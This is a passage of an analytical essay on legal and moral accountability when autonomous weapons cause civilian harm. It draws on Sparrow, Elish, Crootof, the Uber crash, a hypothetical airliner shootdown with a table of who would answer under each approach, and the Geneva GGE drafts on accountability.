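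Today's air-defence batteries mostly lack that kind of autonomy. People wrote the criteria that Patriot's software applied to the Tornado, and the British inquiry could identify which were too broad. Sparrow's argument is stronger for a weapon that has learned from data to recognise targets, when neither its makers nor its users can explain how it does so.

Temple Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* also argues that international criminal law has a serious gap, but one of its examples is the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone. The standard version is known to fly to coordinates that people enter before launch, so finding a responsible person should be no harder than for a cruise missile.

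Governments that oppose new rules reply that commanders and states already answer under existing law. Israel told experts meeting in Geneva that this law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions, according to a United Nations transcript. The argument is fairly strong for states, whose responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. It is weaker for individuals, though a gap in individual responsibility is not always unjust, since soldiers who make reasonable mistakes with ordinary rifles also go unpunished. The gap is more worrying when the designer trusted the tests, the commander trusted the designer and the operator trusted the label, because each may have acted reasonably and the victims then have no individual to accuse.

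The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator is a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for a failure they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft.

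Another example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that Uber's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case fits Elish's pattern only partly, because police concluded that Vasquez had been watching a television programme on a phone, and a driver looking at the road would have had a fair chance of braking.

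In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised controllers on a nearby radar plane, faced a court martial, and it acquitted him.

Sparrow and Elish could both be right about the same accident. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an institution under pressure to name someone may blame the person who was closest to the controls.

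### Tracking, tracing and war torts

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, also philosophers, proposed two conditions for people to have enough control over a system to be responsible for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. A battery meets this condition if the presence of an airliner reliably keeps it from firing. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

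Neither condition requires a person to intervene during the engagement. A close-in gun with good limits and a well-informed captain could satisfy both. A battery could fail both even if its operator approves every label, because the approval may be a reflex. The conditions therefore have an advantage over rules that require only a button. But they are hard to use in court, because how well a system tracks reasons and how fully people understand the system are matters of degree, and the two philosophers do not supply a threshold.

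In *War Torts* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon may seriously violate the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. No one could then be convicted, but a state could still be liable, much as a company pays for an industrial accident without anyone going to prison. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts in war, so victims would no longer have to prove that a mistake was unreasonable.

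One objection to Crootof's proposal is that states may treat compensation as a fee for using these weapons. In the Iran Air 655 settlement, the United States paid $300,000 for each victim who had been earning a wage, and less for the others. At that rate, 160 deaths would cost at most $48 million, which is small compared with the price of a long-range missile battery. Unless awards were much higher, the proposal would therefore help families more than it would deter states. It also depends on states agreeing to be sued, which they have good reason to avoid.

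### An airliner, a sergeant and eight seconds

Suppose an air-defence battery protects a military base near a civilian airport. It is in automatic mode, so it fires unless a sergeant vetoes the launch. One night the software labels a climbing airliner a cruise missile. The sergeant has eight seconds to veto, sees nothing that contradicts the label and lets the launch proceed. The interceptor kills all 160 people aboard the airliner.

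The army had approved the classification criteria. The maker had warned in writing that climbing aircraft sometimes met those criteria. A colonel who had read the warning left the automatic mode on all night, although nobody expected an attack.

| Approach | Who answers | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| British driving rules, copied | The organisation authorised to answer for the software | The sergeant let a request to intervene run out |
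| German driving rules, copied | The state pays, as the battery's keeper | The error was obvious, so the sergeant answers too |
| War crimes law | Probably nobody | Somebody knew that the target was an airliner |
| Military law on negligence | The colonel | An attack was expected |
| US law on makers | Not the maker | The maker hid the fault (outside combat) |
| State responsibility | The state, if a tribunal finds a breach | The mistake counts as reasonable and therefore lawful |
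| Sparrow | The colonel and those who approved the criteria | The weapon had learned to choose targets in ways nobody could predict |
| Elish | Many people, though the sergeant may take the blame | The sergeant had real control |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The colonel, who knew the weapon's limits | Nobody in the chain understood them |
| Crootof | The state | Nothing, under the 2022 version |

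The sergeant bears little blame in almost every row. UN Regulation No. 157 gives a motorist at least ten seconds before the car may normally begin to stop by itself, so a driver in the same position would still be within the time allowed. The sergeant's share of the outcome would also be close to zero by Douer and Meyer's measure. But if the console had a flight schedule showing an airliner taking off at that minute, eight seconds might be enough to notice the match, and failing to look would be a lapse.

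The colonel's responsibility depends on having received the warning. If the warning had stayed in a procurement office, the colonel could plausibly claim ignorance, and attention would turn to the officials who failed to pass it on. An army that wants someone to answer for its weapons therefore has to make sure that test results reach the people who activate those weapons.

### Accountability in the Geneva texts

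In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS devoted a separate part to accountability. It began with the principle that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The draft then set out duties for states, some with "must" and some with "should":

- They must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
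- They should provide understandable displays, instructions, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do.
- They must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction.
- They must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war, and to act on them.

The chair softened this part in the revision of 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, two of the paragraphs now took more account of differences between states' obligations, and one of them kept only its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". According to another United Nations transcript, the chair also clarified that the duty to investigate concerns a state's own use of the weapons, not incidents caused by other states.

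The chair told the preparatory committee that the adopted report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript. The United Nations record shows that Turkey, in its statement on the report, interpreted "must" as referring only to obligations that each state already has. Under that interpretation, the report gives victims no new claim.

The experts also argued about supervisors with only seconds to act. Ireland had proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

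In the same United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate distinguished acting with care from keeping the capacity to act. If only care is required, a diligent commander has met the duty, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. A duty to keep the capacity to act would also let a court examine whether anyone could have stopped the battery. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

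The accountability part of the December draft did not mention manufacturers or compensation. It also relied on internal investigations, in which a state examines its own forces. Iran was in that position after Flight 752, although it led the inquiry because the airliner had crashed on its territory. Outsiders can check such an inquiry only if there is good evidence. German law requires an automated car to record whether the driver or the system was in control and when the system signalled the driver to take over, but the December draft set no such duty for weapons. A later draft introduced "traceability", which Mexico welcomed as a foundation for accountability, according to a United Nations transcript. To judge the sergeant fairly, an investigator would need a record of what the display showed during those eight seconds, as well as the weapon's internal data.
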